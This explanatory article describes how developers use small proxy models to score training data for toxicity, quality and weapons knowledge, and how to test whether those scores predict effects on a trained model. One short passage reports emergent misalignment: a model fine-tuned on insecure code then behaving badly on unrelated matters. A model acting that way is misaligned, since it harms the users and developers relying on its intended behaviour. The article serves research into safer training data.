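# Using small proxy models to score training data for toxicity, quality and values

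## How small models score training data

A large language model gets its abilities and many of its faults from its training text. There is too much of this text to check by hand, so developers use far smaller models for most of the sorting. A small model might grade each web page for toxicity, educational value or knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, and the developers then remove, keep or repeat pages according to the grades. The small model is called the proxy model, and the model finally trained on the selected data is the target model. A score is the number that a classifier or other method gives to a token, a document or a whole dataset. Developers assume that a document's score corresponds to a particular effect on the target model, but this assumption can fail in several ways.

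Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, a model adjusts its parameters (its internal numerical weights) to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous body of mostly web text. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a much smaller set of examples, often requests paired with good answers, to give it a particular skill or manner. Proxy models screen data for both stages, but the volume of data is mainly a problem in pretraining. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes starting from 245 billion raw web pages and ending with a training run of 23.8 trillion tokens. A fine-tuning set may hold only thousands of examples, few enough for a large model to grade every one.

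### The cost of reading a corpus

A model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to process one token and about 6N to learn from it, according to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). *CWM* (2025) derives the same figures for a single layer. The forward pass takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, and the backward pass, which computes how to change the weights, takes about twice as much work. Reading a corpus with a model as large as the target therefore takes about a third of the computation needed to train the target on it.

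In practice, developers score far more text than they keep, which increases the compute used for scoring relative to training. If the scorer has n parameters, the target model has N, and developers keep a fraction k of the tokens and train on them once, scoring takes n/(3Nk) times as much compute as training. If a 70-billion-parameter model scores all the text for a 7-billion-parameter target and developers keep one token in ten, scoring takes about 33 times as much compute as training. With a 100-million-parameter scorer, it takes about 5% as much.

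Reported figures agree with these calculations. Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026), in *LittleLearner*, wanted to pick out the elementary-school material in FineWeb-Edu, a large public collection of educational web text. Having Google's Gemini Flash label all 6.95 billion samples, at $0.0066 each, would have cost about $46 million. The 5-billion-parameter model they went on to train took 100 hours on eight GPUs. Even small scorers need a lot of compute on large datasets. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports 6,000 hours of H100 GPU time to run a small classifier over 15 trillion tokens. *MiniCPM4* (2025) reports a similar figure for a classifier based on a language model, and under 1,000 hours on a single server with 80 CPUs and no GPU for the simplest kind of text classifier.

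### What the small model does

The proxy model usually takes text as input and outputs a score. The methods that need the least compute are very simple. A blocklist only checks for forbidden terms. FastText, the tool in the *MiniCPM4* comparison, learns a list of numbers for each word or short word sequence, averages these lists over the document and classifies the average. It is very fast but loses most of the word order, so it may confuse a news report about a chemical attack with instructions for one, because the two share much of their vocabulary.

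Encoders modeled on BERT, a 2018 language model, need more compute but take context into account. They process a passage in both directions, so the word "virus" can get a different internal representation in a medical text than in one on computer security. ModernBERT-large, a common choice, has 395 million parameters. The next step up is a small generative language model fine-tuned to classify text. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried nearly the whole range of methods at the AI company Anthropic, from matching the names of dangerous substances to prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written definition of harm. They judged Sonnet too expensive to run over the entire pretraining corpus, so they used a much smaller fine-tuned model.

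One small model can also check text for many attributes at once. The annotator in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) is a light classifier on top of a 0.6-billion-parameter embedding model, which turns a passage into a list of numbers representing its content. It was built to label 1.5 trillion tokens with 33,732 different labels. Nearly all of these concern subject matter, and eight concern alignment, meaning whether an AI system behaves as its developers intend.

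Developers can also use the proxy model's activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. They apply a probe, which is a simple classifier or direction, to these activations. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, fit a probe to the activations of a 224-million-parameter model to mark individual medical tokens in otherwise unrelated documents.

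Small models can also score examples using gradients. The gradient of an example is the direction in parameter space in which the model's error on that example rises fastest, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. If g is the gradient of one training example and h is the gradient of the error on a sample of some behaviour, such as giving harmful advice, then a small training step of size η on the example changes the error on the behaviour by about −η(g·h). A large positive g·h therefore means that training on the example makes the behaviour more likely. Such estimates, usually with further corrections, are called influence scores. Their advantage is that they measure an example's effect, not its content, but they need a backward pass for every example, and the effect they estimate is on the model that supplied the gradients.

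In the third use, developers train small models on different data recipes and compare the results, rather than grading single documents. A recipe is a complete way of building a dataset, from sources and filters to proportions. Reflection tested each proposed change to its data on a series of models with about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters (those used for any one token) before training the 23-billion version. This method comes closest to measuring how the data will affect the final model, but it is also by far the slowest way to get each answer, because every recipe requires at least one training run.

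### From a property to a trained model

When a small model reads and scores documents directly, developers follow much the same steps whether they are looking for good prose or dangerous biology. They first define the property they want to score. The FineWeb-Edu team asked a large model to rate pages from 0 to 5 for educational quality, adding points for each criterion a page met. They also told it to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that it would not favour highly technical pages such as abstracts of research papers. Anyone who later uses the classifier therefore adopts a definition of "educational" that favours school-level material.

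A large model then labels a sample of the data, and small models learn from those labels. In the FineWeb-Edu recipe (2024), Llama-3-70B-Instruct rated 460,000 random pages. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) follows nearly the same procedure for German. A newer Llama model rates 500,000 documents, and three small scorers learn to rate coherence, information value and educational quality. *Co-LMLM* (2026) uses the same idea to mark factual statements. Gemini 3.1 Pro annotates a small seed set, and two annotators that are cheaper to run learn from it and annotate the rest of the corpus.

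Labels are scarcer for dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) began with papers that experts had sorted into general biology and biology relevant to weapons. Nearly all were scientific articles, but the same knowledge may appear on the web in a lecture transcript or an exam, so they had a language model rewrite papers in those forms. They also added web pages that Llama 3.3 70B had labelled. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents for testing their classifiers, so they generated both the harmful and the harmless ones.

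The developers then train the scorer on most of the labels and hold some back for testing. FineWeb-Edu's scorer is a linear regression on top of a frozen embedding model, fitted to 410,000 of the ratings. Its test score measures agreement with Llama's ratings on the other 50,000 or so pages, so a scorer with a perfect score would still misrate any kind of page that Llama misrates.

Someone then has to choose a threshold, the score above which the filter removes a document (or below which it does, for a quality filter). Rathi and Radford chose the threshold that gave the best balance of errors on held-out text. The FineWeb-Edu team compared several and chose 3 out of 5 for its effect on benchmarks. For filters that target weapons knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues used 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas Chen and colleagues report their main result at 0.939. The raw thresholds cannot be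 compared because each depends on how its classifier distributes scores, and a score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90% chance that a document contains what the filter targets.

Filtering usually runs in stages, starting with the method that needs the least computation. O'Brien and colleagues first checked every document against a blocklist of 6,178 terms. About 92% of pretraining documents contained too few of the terms to need further review, and in the fullest version of the pipeline a ModernBERT classifier reviewed the rest. It read long documents in chunks and flagged the whole document if any chunk crossed the threshold, which gives long documents more chances of a false alarm. The whole pipeline added 0.83% to the computation of the training run, and about two thirds of that went to the large model that prepared the classifier's training material. Li and colleagues likewise applied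 a word-difficulty rule and fastText before a ModernBERT classifier that took 50 times as much computation to run, so only about 266 million samples reached ModernBERT.

Finally, the developers train the target model on the filtered data. Careful developers also train a second model on the same amount of unfiltered data, because they need the comparison to tell what effect the filter had.

### Measuring agreement with the labels

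Four statistics describe how well a scorer matches its labels. Recall is the share of harmful documents that the filter removes. Precision is the share of removed documents that are harmful. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R), and is high only when both are high. AUC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate. It does not depend on a threshold and equals the probability that a random harmful document scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

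A classifier can score very well on a test set and still make a filter that removes mostly harmless text. In an invented corpus of one million documents, of which 1,000 are harmful, a classifier with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would flag 950 harmful documents and 9,990 harmless ones, so about 91% of the documents removed would be harmless. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless documents, about 99% of the documents flagged by the same classifier would be harmful.

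| | Corpus | Balanced test set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful documents | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmless documents | 999,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful documents removed | 950 | 950 |
| Harmless documents removed | 9,990 | 10 |
| Recall | 95% | 95% |
| Precision | about 9% | about 99% |
| F1 | about 0.16 | about 0.97 |

The classifier is the same in both columns. Precision is low on the corpus because harmful text is rare there, so the 1% of harmless documents wrongly flagged outnumber the harmful ones correctly flagged, even though the classifier catches nearly all of the harmful ones. AUC doesn't reflect this low precision because it does not depend on how common harmful documents are, and for this classifier it must be at least 0.94. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for precision on the corpus to reach even 50%.

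Real test sets show the same sensitivity to rarity. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist had a precision of 58% on a test set drawn from the expert-sorted collections and 44% after they added web pages, while recall was 98% on both. More than a third of the second test set was dangerous biology, a far higher share than in any web corpus. Reflection handled rarity more carefully when it built a detector for pages where its text-recognition software got stuck repeating itself. Its engineers oversampled likely failures to have enough to count, then weighted the sample back to the proportions of the full corpus. They measured 89.5% precision and a false-positive rate of 0.06% on clean pages.

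Low precision can be tolerable. In the invented corpus, the filter removes 1% of the harmless text, which would barely affect a target model if the losses were random. But they seldom are, because a weapons filter wrongly removes ordinary virology and chemistry, and a toxicity filter may remove frank discussion of abuse. The loss can therefore fall heavily on a single subject. The 50 harmful documents the filter misses may matter more or less than the 9,990 harmless ones it removes, and F1 cannot be used to determine which, since it does not measure what the documents contain.

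How strict a filter should be also depends on its purpose. Li and colleagues wanted a corpus with almost nothing above fifth-grade level, so they accepted a filter that rejected about 65% of genuine elementary-school passages in their test. They call this prioritizing precision over recall, because they treat the text to keep as the positive class. A safety team that treats the text to remove as the positive class would call the same strictness prioritizing recall over precision.

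### Label accuracy, training effect and transfer

The last few paragraphs concern label accuracy, which is how well scores agree with the labels that people or stronger models give. This is separate from the training effect, which is how the target model's behaviour changes when developers remove, add or reweight the data. Both are separate from transfer, which is whether a score or ranking from one model holds for another, usually larger, one.

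Accurate labels do not guarantee the intended training effect, which depends on what a model learns from the text. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this gap in their method. Their classifier finds tokens related to medical knowledge, but they want to remove whatever improves medical ability, which may include text with no medical content. The test documents can also differ from the real corpus, which may be why the classifier with the best F1 in Chen and colleagues' tests did not produce the best filter. Reflection says in the *Beam Model Technical Report* that agreement with human judgments need not predict the benefit to training, although the two measures ranked the classifiers in the same order in its own comparison.

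Fine-tuning a model on narrowly flawed data can cause broad bad behaviour, which is called emergent misalignment. In the example that *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examines, developers fine-tune a model on code with security holes, and it then behaves badly in matters unrelated to code. A toxicity classifier could correctly grade each of those examples as free of insults and threats, but its scores would not reveal their combined effect on the model.

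Data that improves one model may not improve another. Larger models can learn useful things from text that only hinders a small one, and they may need fewer examples to learn something harmful. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compared filtering thresholds using the same documents and scores. Keeping only the top-scoring 3% of tokens worked best for small training runs, but lighter filtering worked better as runs grew. Scores from activations or gradients may also fail to transfer because they depend on directions inside one model, and a model with a different architecture or training history may not have matching directions. Proxies can also be too small to show anything. Reflection found little signal in training runs below half a billion active parameters.

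## How a wrong ranking is detected

A ranking is wrong when its order doesn't match the data's real effects in training. Developers can't detect this from the scores alone. They have to compare the scores with other evidence, which can take anything from an afternoon of reading to thousands of training runs.

### Checks that need no training

The easiest check is to read some of the documents. A developer splits the scores into bands, such as ten groups of equal size, and reads a random sample from each. Reading only what the filter removed would reveal its false alarms but not the harmful documents it missed. Samples from the low bands have to be large, because misses are rare there. If a reader finds nothing harmful in 300 random documents, the true share of harmful documents could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence), or ten million documents in a billion.

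Reading the top-ranked examples can also make a wrong ranking seem right. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) compares methods for tracing an image model's output to its training images. Some of these methods rank images only by visual similarity, without information about the model, yet their top-ranked images look plausible too.

A stronger model can relabel far more documents than people can read. It should not be the model whose labels trained the scorer, because that model would probably repeat its earlier mistakes, which would look like agreement with the scorer. The documents should also come from the real corpus, because generated ones, like those of Chen and colleagues, may be more uniform and more obviously harmful or harmless than web pages.

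Developers can also compare how much the filter removes across topics and groups of writers. Suppose it removes 6% of posts in one dialect and 2% in another. Either the first group wrote more toxic posts, or the scorer mistakes features of the dialect for toxicity. To find out, someone has to label a sample of posts from each group and compare the share of harmless posts that the filter removes (the false-positive rate).

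### The retraining test

The retraining test measures how the scored data affects a trained model, which checks of label accuracy don't measure. Developers remove the highest-scored share of the data, train on the rest and measure the behaviour they want to change. They repeat this with the lowest-scored share and with a random share of the same size. If medical answers are scored for bad advice, removing the top tenth should reduce the model's bad advice by more than removing a random tenth. Removing the bottom tenth should reduce it by less, or even increase it, because bad answers then make up more of what remains.

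Developers need the random removal because removing any data changes the model. A model fine-tuned on fewer examples may give bad advice less often because it has learned less of everything. For the same reason, developers should match the two removed shares by tokens as well as documents, keep the learning rate (the size of each training step) the same, and test ordinary abilities alongside the harmful behaviour. If a weapons filter removes mostly chemistry, the model may get worse at weapons questions because it has lost chemistry in general, and removing a random share would not rule this out. A further run that removes harmless chemistry would distinguish this effect from the loss of weapons content.

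Removing the lowest-scored share also guards against confusing sign conventions and so removing the wrong end of the ranking. In *MathaMAGICal* (2026), a positive score marks training data whose removal lowers the model's error, while in *LoRIF* (2026) a positive score means that removal is predicted to raise it.

Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* uses a stronger intervention. The company ranked preference data, in which each example pairs a better answer with a worse one. It then retrained from the same checkpoint (a saved version of the model) three times, once without the 30,000 highest-ranked examples, once with the better and worse answers swapped in those examples, and once on the unmodified data. The harmful behaviour had emerged by itself during the training of the OLMo 2 models, so the test is more realistic than one with planted examples, which may be unusually easy to find.

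Removing the two ends of the ranking is a weak test of the middle, where many thresholds lie. Developers can test the middle by training a separate model on each score band, using equal amounts of data. If the measured behaviour changes steadily from band to band, the scores are informative throughout the ranking. If only the top band stands out, the scorer detects extreme cases but orders the rest almost arbitrarily. Comparing thresholds, as in the FineWeb-Edu experiments, is less informative here because the datasets overlap. Every document that scores at least 4 is also in the set that scores at least 3.

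### Comparing two rankings

When developers use small training runs to compare whole datasets, they have two rankings to check against each other, the proxy model's and the target model's. In this invented example, 1 is the best dataset:

| Dataset | A | B | C | D | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rank with the proxy model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Rank with the target model | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
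| Squared difference | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Spearman correlation measures how closely two rankings match, from −1 for exactly opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. With n datasets and no ties, it equals 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Here S is 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs that both models put in the same order. Five datasets form ten pairs, and the models order only two of them differently (A and B, D and E), so they agree on eight of the ten.

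A developer who follows the proxy will choose A when B is better, even though both figures look good. If the target model had ranked the datasets 1, 2, 5, 4, 3, the correlation would be only 0.6, but the proxy would have picked the best dataset. Neither statistic measures how much better the target model does with B than with A, a difference that could be negligible or several points. Five datasets is also a very small sample. Eight of the 120 possible orders give a correlation of at least 0.8, so a random ranking would do this well about one time in fifteen.

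### Predicting the results of random subsets

Researchers often check scores on individual examples with the linear datamodeling score. They draw many random subsets of the training data, train a model on each, and test each model on the same question. They predict each model's result by adding up the scores of the examples in its subset. The linear datamodeling score is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual results across the subsets, usually averaged over many test questions.

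In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) used this measure to test whether scores from small image classifiers could predict the behaviour of larger ones. On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, the largest model's own scores reached only about 0.21, and scores from models up to 1,000 times smaller reached 0.19. The small models' scores were therefore almost as predictive as the large model's, but all of them were weak predictors. The paper attributes the low values to the limits of current scoring methods and to randomness in training.

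The method also assumes that effects add up. If two documents teach the same fact, removing either one may change nothing, while removing both prevents the model from learning it, and no pair of fixed scores can represent this. Random subsets also differ from filtered data, because a filter removes one end of the ranking all at once. A good linear datamodeling score therefore does not replace a retraining test of the actual filter. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that researchers should judge such scores by their usefulness for pretraining decisions, and notes that the examples with the most influence in the past need not be the best to train on next.

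*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) contrasts the linear datamodeling score with an evaluation that takes less compute because it needs no retraining. This evaluation checks whether a method ranks known supporting examples first. For instance, if a model states a fact, the training sentences that contain the fact should rank highest. However, this only tests whether a method finds related text, which may not be what changed the model.

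### Differences between training runs

Two training runs on the same data produce somewhat different models if their random seeds differ, because the seed determines things such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. This variation limits how accurate any proxy can appear. Suppose the true effects of several datasets have a standard deviation of one point, and the results for each dataset also have a standard deviation of one point across seeds. Half of the variance in a set of single runs is then noise. If the target model is trained once on every dataset and then again with new seeds, the two sets of results will correlate at only about 0.5.

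If repeated runs of the target model on the same datasets correlate at 0.5, an equally noisy proxy can't be expected to correlate with the target above 0.5, even when the datasets affect both models identically. Removing all noise from the proxy's results raises the limit to the square root of 0.5, about 0.71, because the target's results are still noisy. Averaging four runs per dataset for both models raises it to 0.8. A correlation of 0.5 between proxy and target could therefore mean poor transfer or perfect transfer hidden by noise, and developers need repeated runs of each model to tell which.

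Many researchers try to account for variation between training runs by collecting more responses from each model, but this only measures that model more precisely. Suppose the true rate of harmful answers averages about 50% across training runs, with a standard deviation of five points. With 1,000 responses from one run, the standard error of the estimated average is about 5.2 points, and 10,000 responses only reduce it to about 5.0. With 100 responses from each of ten runs, it is about 2.2 points. The number of independent training runs therefore matters more than the number of responses.

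Checking a ranking by retraining can take thousands of runs. *LoRIF* measured the effect of removing single examples from the fine-tuning data of GPT-2 small, an early language model. For each of 50 seeds, it trained one model on all the data and 50 more that each lacked one example, 2,550 models in all. It compared models with the same seed and kept the rest of the training order unchanged so that most of the noise would cancel out. It also chose the 50 examples at random before computing any scores, so the test was not limited to examples the method ranked highly. *RL-IF* (2026) describes a similar effort for simulated robots that learn by trial and error, with 100 random subsets and 32 retraining runs for each.

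The effects of removing more data are easier to detect, but a developer may plan to remove only a little. The effect can also depend on when in training the data appears. *MathaMAGICal* reports 48 retraining runs for each of four stretches of training, with each run leaving out 1% of the data. The spread of the effects was 44 times smaller in the last stretch than in the first. Unless the noise shrinks as much, a test late in training needs many more runs to find a difference.

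The random control varies too, because it depends on which examples are drawn. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model separately on each of three random selections of the same size. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 60.9%, 59.4% and 60.2%. Data chosen by LESS, a gradient-based method, gave 60.0%. If LESS had been compared with only one random selection, it could have looked better or worse than random selection.

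### Finding unsafe examples in DATE-LM

DATE-LM is a benchmark for data attribution methods, which trace a model's behaviour to its training examples. In its toxicity and bias test, Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe conversations among 10,000 ordinary ones, using three collections of unsafe material (ToxicChat, XSTest-response and JailbreakBench). Each method received 10 to 30 further unsafe examples as a reference and had to rank the training data by its relation to them. The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores less than 0.01 here because unsafe examples made up less than 1% of the data.

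The researchers tested several gradient methods on three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. LESS adjusts each gradient for the way the training algorithm scales its steps, then measures how closely the gradients of two examples align. Representation similarity, which they treat as a simple baseline, compares the model's final-layer activations instead. They also tested content moderation classifiers, such as Wildguard, which need no access to the trained model.

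Representation similarity, a simple method, at first averaged 0.989 over the three collections on the 8-billion-parameter model, against 0.827 for Wildguard and 0.627 for LESS. Jiao and colleagues then added about 100 safe responses to harmful requests, such as refusals. Representation similarity fell to 0.585 and LESS to 0.372, while Wildguard barely changed, at 0.817. The attribution methods had confused refusals with unsafe answers because the two look alike, and a filter with this fault would remove examples that teach a model to refuse. Even without the refusals, two other moderation classifiers scored well below Wildguard, with ShieldGemma averaging 0.525 and AEGIS-Defensive 0.332.

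The gradient methods also depended heavily on the reference. LESS ranked the JailbreakBench examples perfectly on Pythia-1B, one of the smaller models, when the reference was unsafe answers from the dataset. LESS's AUPRC was 0.002 when the reference was Pythia-1B's own unsafe answers.

The researchers then removed the 30 highest-ranked examples and retrained, using the data without added refusals. GPT-4o graded the new models' answers, and the last column of the table gives the share with the worst grade. GradSafe, another baseline, compares the gradients of each text with those of known unsafe examples. These are the JailbreakBench results for the 8-billion-parameter model:

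| Data removed | AUPRC without refusals | AUPRC with refusals | Harmful answers after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | – | – | 60.0% |
| Top 30 by Wildguard | 0.989 | 0.972 | 58.7% |
| Top 30 by representation similarity | 0.980 | 0.514 | 74.0% |
| Top 30 by GradSafe | 0.802 | 0.802 | 70.0% |
| Top 30 by LESS | 0.767 | 0.114 | 55.3% |
| All unsafe examples | – | – | 56.0% |

Representation similarity had almost perfect label accuracy, yet removing the examples it found was followed by more harmful answers. Without refusals, LESS had the lowest AUPRC of the four methods but also the lowest rate of harmful answers. Across three models and three collections, Wildguard had a higher AUPRC than LESS in seven of nine cases, but retraining after filtering with LESS gave fewer harmful answers in all nine. This is reasonable evidence that methods can rank differently by label accuracy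 than by training effect, although AUPRC describes the whole ranking and the retraining used only the top 30.

The individual percentages are much less reliable. The researchers averaged over five rounds of answers, not over several training runs, and the rates are consistent with a test of only 30 prompts. LESS ranked the examples perfectly on Pythia-1B, so all 30 JailbreakBench examples it removed must have been unsafe. Yet the rate of harmful answers rose from 38.7% to 42.0% after their removal, and it also rose after each of the other three removals. The most likely explanation is chance differences between training runs. The comparison also lacks runs with 30 randomly chosen examples removed. Such a set would include an unsafe example only about a fifth of the time, so a few of these runs would have shown how much the rate varies by chance.

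In a test on facts, too, the method that was better at finding supporting text was worse at finding influential text. On an older benchmark, keyword search placed 87% of the known supporting sentences in its top 50 for the 8-billion-parameter model, while LESS placed less than 4% in its top 50. But when the researchers retrained the model without keyword search's top ten examples, it still got 39% of the facts right, compared with 29% when they removed LESS's top ten.

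Simple methods worked better when the aim was to choose good pretraining data. A 1-billion-parameter model averaged 50.6% on seven tests when trained on data selected with the FineWeb-Edu classifier, compared with 49.8% for random data. Gradient similarity reached 50.3% and took about ten times as much computation as the classifier. Repeated runs differed by no more than about 0.1 points, so the classifier's lead is probably real.

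Other work has tried to improve how well attribution finds unsafe data. *IF-GUIDE*, by Coalson, Bae and colleagues, also found that standard influence functions, the classic gradient method, were ineffective at finding harmful training records, and introduced a version that scores single tokens. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* traces part of the problem to the reference examples. A few critical tokens make a text unsafe, but the text also contains many neutral ones, such as common function words and harmless facts, which make the comparison less accurate. Its method reduces the effect of neutral tokens in both the training and the reference texts. It did better than methods based mostly on moderation classifiers at finding jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and gender bias. The method might also help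 separate refusals from unsafe answers, since the two share much of their neutral wording, but DATE-LM's comparison does not include it.

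## Toxicity and quality scores on web text

Developers most often score web text for toxicity and quality. A toxicity filter removes toxic text and keeps the rest, whereas a quality filter usually keeps text that resembles chosen examples. Researchers who trained target models on text filtered in both ways found that each filter also changes abilities its developers did not mean to change.

### From word lists to classifiers

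The simplest toxicity filter is a blocklist. C4, a collection of web pages from 2019, excludes every page that contained a word on a public list of obscenities. Such a filter treats a sex education page like pornography if both contain a listed word. Blocklists can also match ordinary phrases. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) applied a list of hate-speech terms to samples of the web, and the five most frequent matches included "married to" and "of white".

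Classifiers take more of the wording into account. The best known is the Perspective API, an online service from Google's Jigsaw unit. It was trained on forum comments that people had rated for profanity, insults, threats and attacks on identity, and it gives each text a toxicity score from 0 to 1. Its documentation recommends thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the user's goals.

Toxicity classifiers disagree about which text is toxic, so a developer who picks one is also picking a definition of toxicity. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran three classifiers on the same sentences. Perspective flagged 459 at a threshold of 0.8, a tool called profanity-check flagged 2,155, and a fastText classifier flagged 2,649. Of the sentences that fastText flagged, profanity-check flagged only 36%.

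In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman and colleagues (2020) ran an early test of such scores in training. They continued pretraining GPT-2 on non-toxic documents and, for comparison, on toxic ones. They also collected sentence openings that tend to draw toxic continuations from a model, and this collection became the usual test of toxic output. Coalson and colleagues, summarising this early work, write that changing the training data generally reduced toxicity less than other methods did.

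### Losses of text by and about minorities

In 2021, Welbl and colleagues and Xu and colleagues separately found that detoxifying a language model made it worse at predicting text by and about minorities. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) summarises both papers as warnings about detoxification methods in general, including data filters. Welbl's group found that using a toxicity classifier directly reduced toxicity more than filtering the training data did, but Xu's group found that direct use did the most damage to predictions of text from underrepresented communities. The cause could be a classifier that mistakes a dialect for abuse, or one that reacts to the name of a group or to insults quoted in writing about discrimination.

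OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, from 2022, describes a similar problem with images. The company used classifiers to filter violent and sexual pictures out of the hundreds of millions of captioned images that trained its image generator. It set the thresholds to catch nearly all such pictures, reasoning that it is much easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget what it has learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, mostly harmless images.

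To check the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier generator, GLIDE, one on filtered and one on unfiltered images. The filtered model produced less explicit content. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, and the filtered model produced almost only men. OpenAI then counted words in the captions before and after filtering, which took a few minutes. Filtering had made the word "woman" 14% less frequent and "man" only 6% less frequent. OpenAI suspected that the dataset showed women in sexualized contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might be biased too.

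To counter this, OpenAI gave some of the remaining images more weight in training. It trained another classifier to predict whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered dataset. An image with an 80% predicted chance of coming from the unfiltered dataset gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, because such images are four times as common there as in the filtered one. OpenAI kept this classifier weak so that it would learn broad categories of image and not just reproduce the filter. With these weights, the 14% fall shrank to 1%, and the 6% fall became a 1% rise. A model fine-tuned with the weights also behaved more like the unfiltered model on the biased prompts. The method can only reweight images that the filter left, so it can't restore a kind of image that the filter removed entirely.

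Stranisci and Hardmeier did for text what the caption counts did for captions. They identified about 128,000 mentions of named people in each of five samples of the web, then counted how many mentions seven filters removed. The C4 word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Perspective removed only 0.13% and 0.11%, so the difference hardly matters. Part of the word list's gap reflects what the filters target, since the Western women they removed most often were pornographic actors. The count covers only people with an entry in Wikidata, a public database, so it can't measure losses of text written by minorities. They did not train a model on the filtered text.

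### The effects of toxicity and quality filters on a target model

Longpre and colleagues ran what is still the fullest test of both filters. They trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, for the same number of steps on different versions of C4 and the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources that include books, research papers and code. The versions differed in age, mix of sources or filtering.

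For toxicity, Longpre and colleagues removed documents that scored above one of five Perspective thresholds. For quality, they used the classifier behind PaLM, an earlier Google model, which compares a page with Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. It scores the best pages near 0 and the worst near 1, and they removed pages above one of four thresholds. They also tried inverse filters, which remove the least toxic or the highest-quality text.

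They measured toxic output by the share of continuations that Perspective scored at 0.5 or more. To measure how well a model recognises toxicity, they fine-tuned it on labelled examples of hate speech and bias and computed the AUC. General ability was the average F1 score on a broad set of question-answering tests, again after fine-tuning. Here F1 measures how far the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the correct one. These are the results for C4, as changes from the model trained on all of it:

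| Text removed from C4 | Data kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Question answering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Pages matching the word list | 79% | −25.6% | −1.8% | – |
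| Least toxic (below 0.06) | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| Quality score above 0.975 | 91% | +7.3% | −0.1% | +2.5% |
| Quality score above 0.95 | 84% | +10.4% | +1.1% | +1.0% |
| Quality score above 0.9 | 73% | +11.1% | +1.2% | +1.2% |
| Quality score above 0.7 | 46% | +9.6% | +1.8% | +0.7% |
| Highest quality (below 0.5) | 73% | +9.7% | −0.9% | −3.1% |

Perspective's scores predicted a training effect, because toxic output fell steadily as the filter got stricter. However, removing the most toxic 2% of C4 made no difference. Most of the reduction came from removing text with middling scores, much of which is harmless. The filter had a weaker effect on the Pile, where even the strictest version reduced toxic output by only 31%. Perspective also removed less text than the word list for a similar reduction. At a threshold of 0.7, it removed 14% of C4 and reduced toxic output by 24%, while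 the word list removed 21% and reduced it by 26%.

The same filters made the models worse at recognising toxicity, which matters if the model will later moderate content. The loss was small until the strictest threshold, and most of it came from DynaHate, a test of deliberately tricky hate speech. Models trained with the inverse filter, which removed only the mildest text, recognised toxicity best.

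The loss in question answering is harder to explain. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that having less training text may have caused it, and they did not train a model on C4 with a random share removed. But the amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because removing the least toxic 8% improved question answering while removing the most toxic 5% reduced it. Each version also had only one training run, so differences of about a percentage point could be chance.

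The rise in toxic output after quality filtering is also less certain than the table suggests. Longpre and colleagues report results for unfiltered C4 twice, once alongside the toxicity filter results and once alongside the quality filter results. On prompts about gender, race and religion, 3.9% of replies were toxic in one set of results and 3.4% in the other. Compared with the higher baseline, quality filtering raises toxic output by about 3–6% instead of 7–11%. Toxic output also rose when they removed the text with the highest quality scores, so the scores do not rank documents by their effect on toxicity.

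Quality filters don't remove toxic text. In the Pile, books had the second-highest quality, after Wikipedia, and far more profane and sexual content than average. Stranisci and Hardmeier saw the same pattern in classifiers they built using GPT-3's method. One that used Wikipedia as its example of quality kept 85% of all sentences and over 90% of the sentences other filters had flagged as harmful.

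This experiment used Perspective to score both the training text and the model's output. If Perspective fails to detect some kind of insult, the filter leaves it in the training data and the test doesn't count it in the model's replies. The measured reduction in toxicity therefore probably overstates what a human reader would notice.

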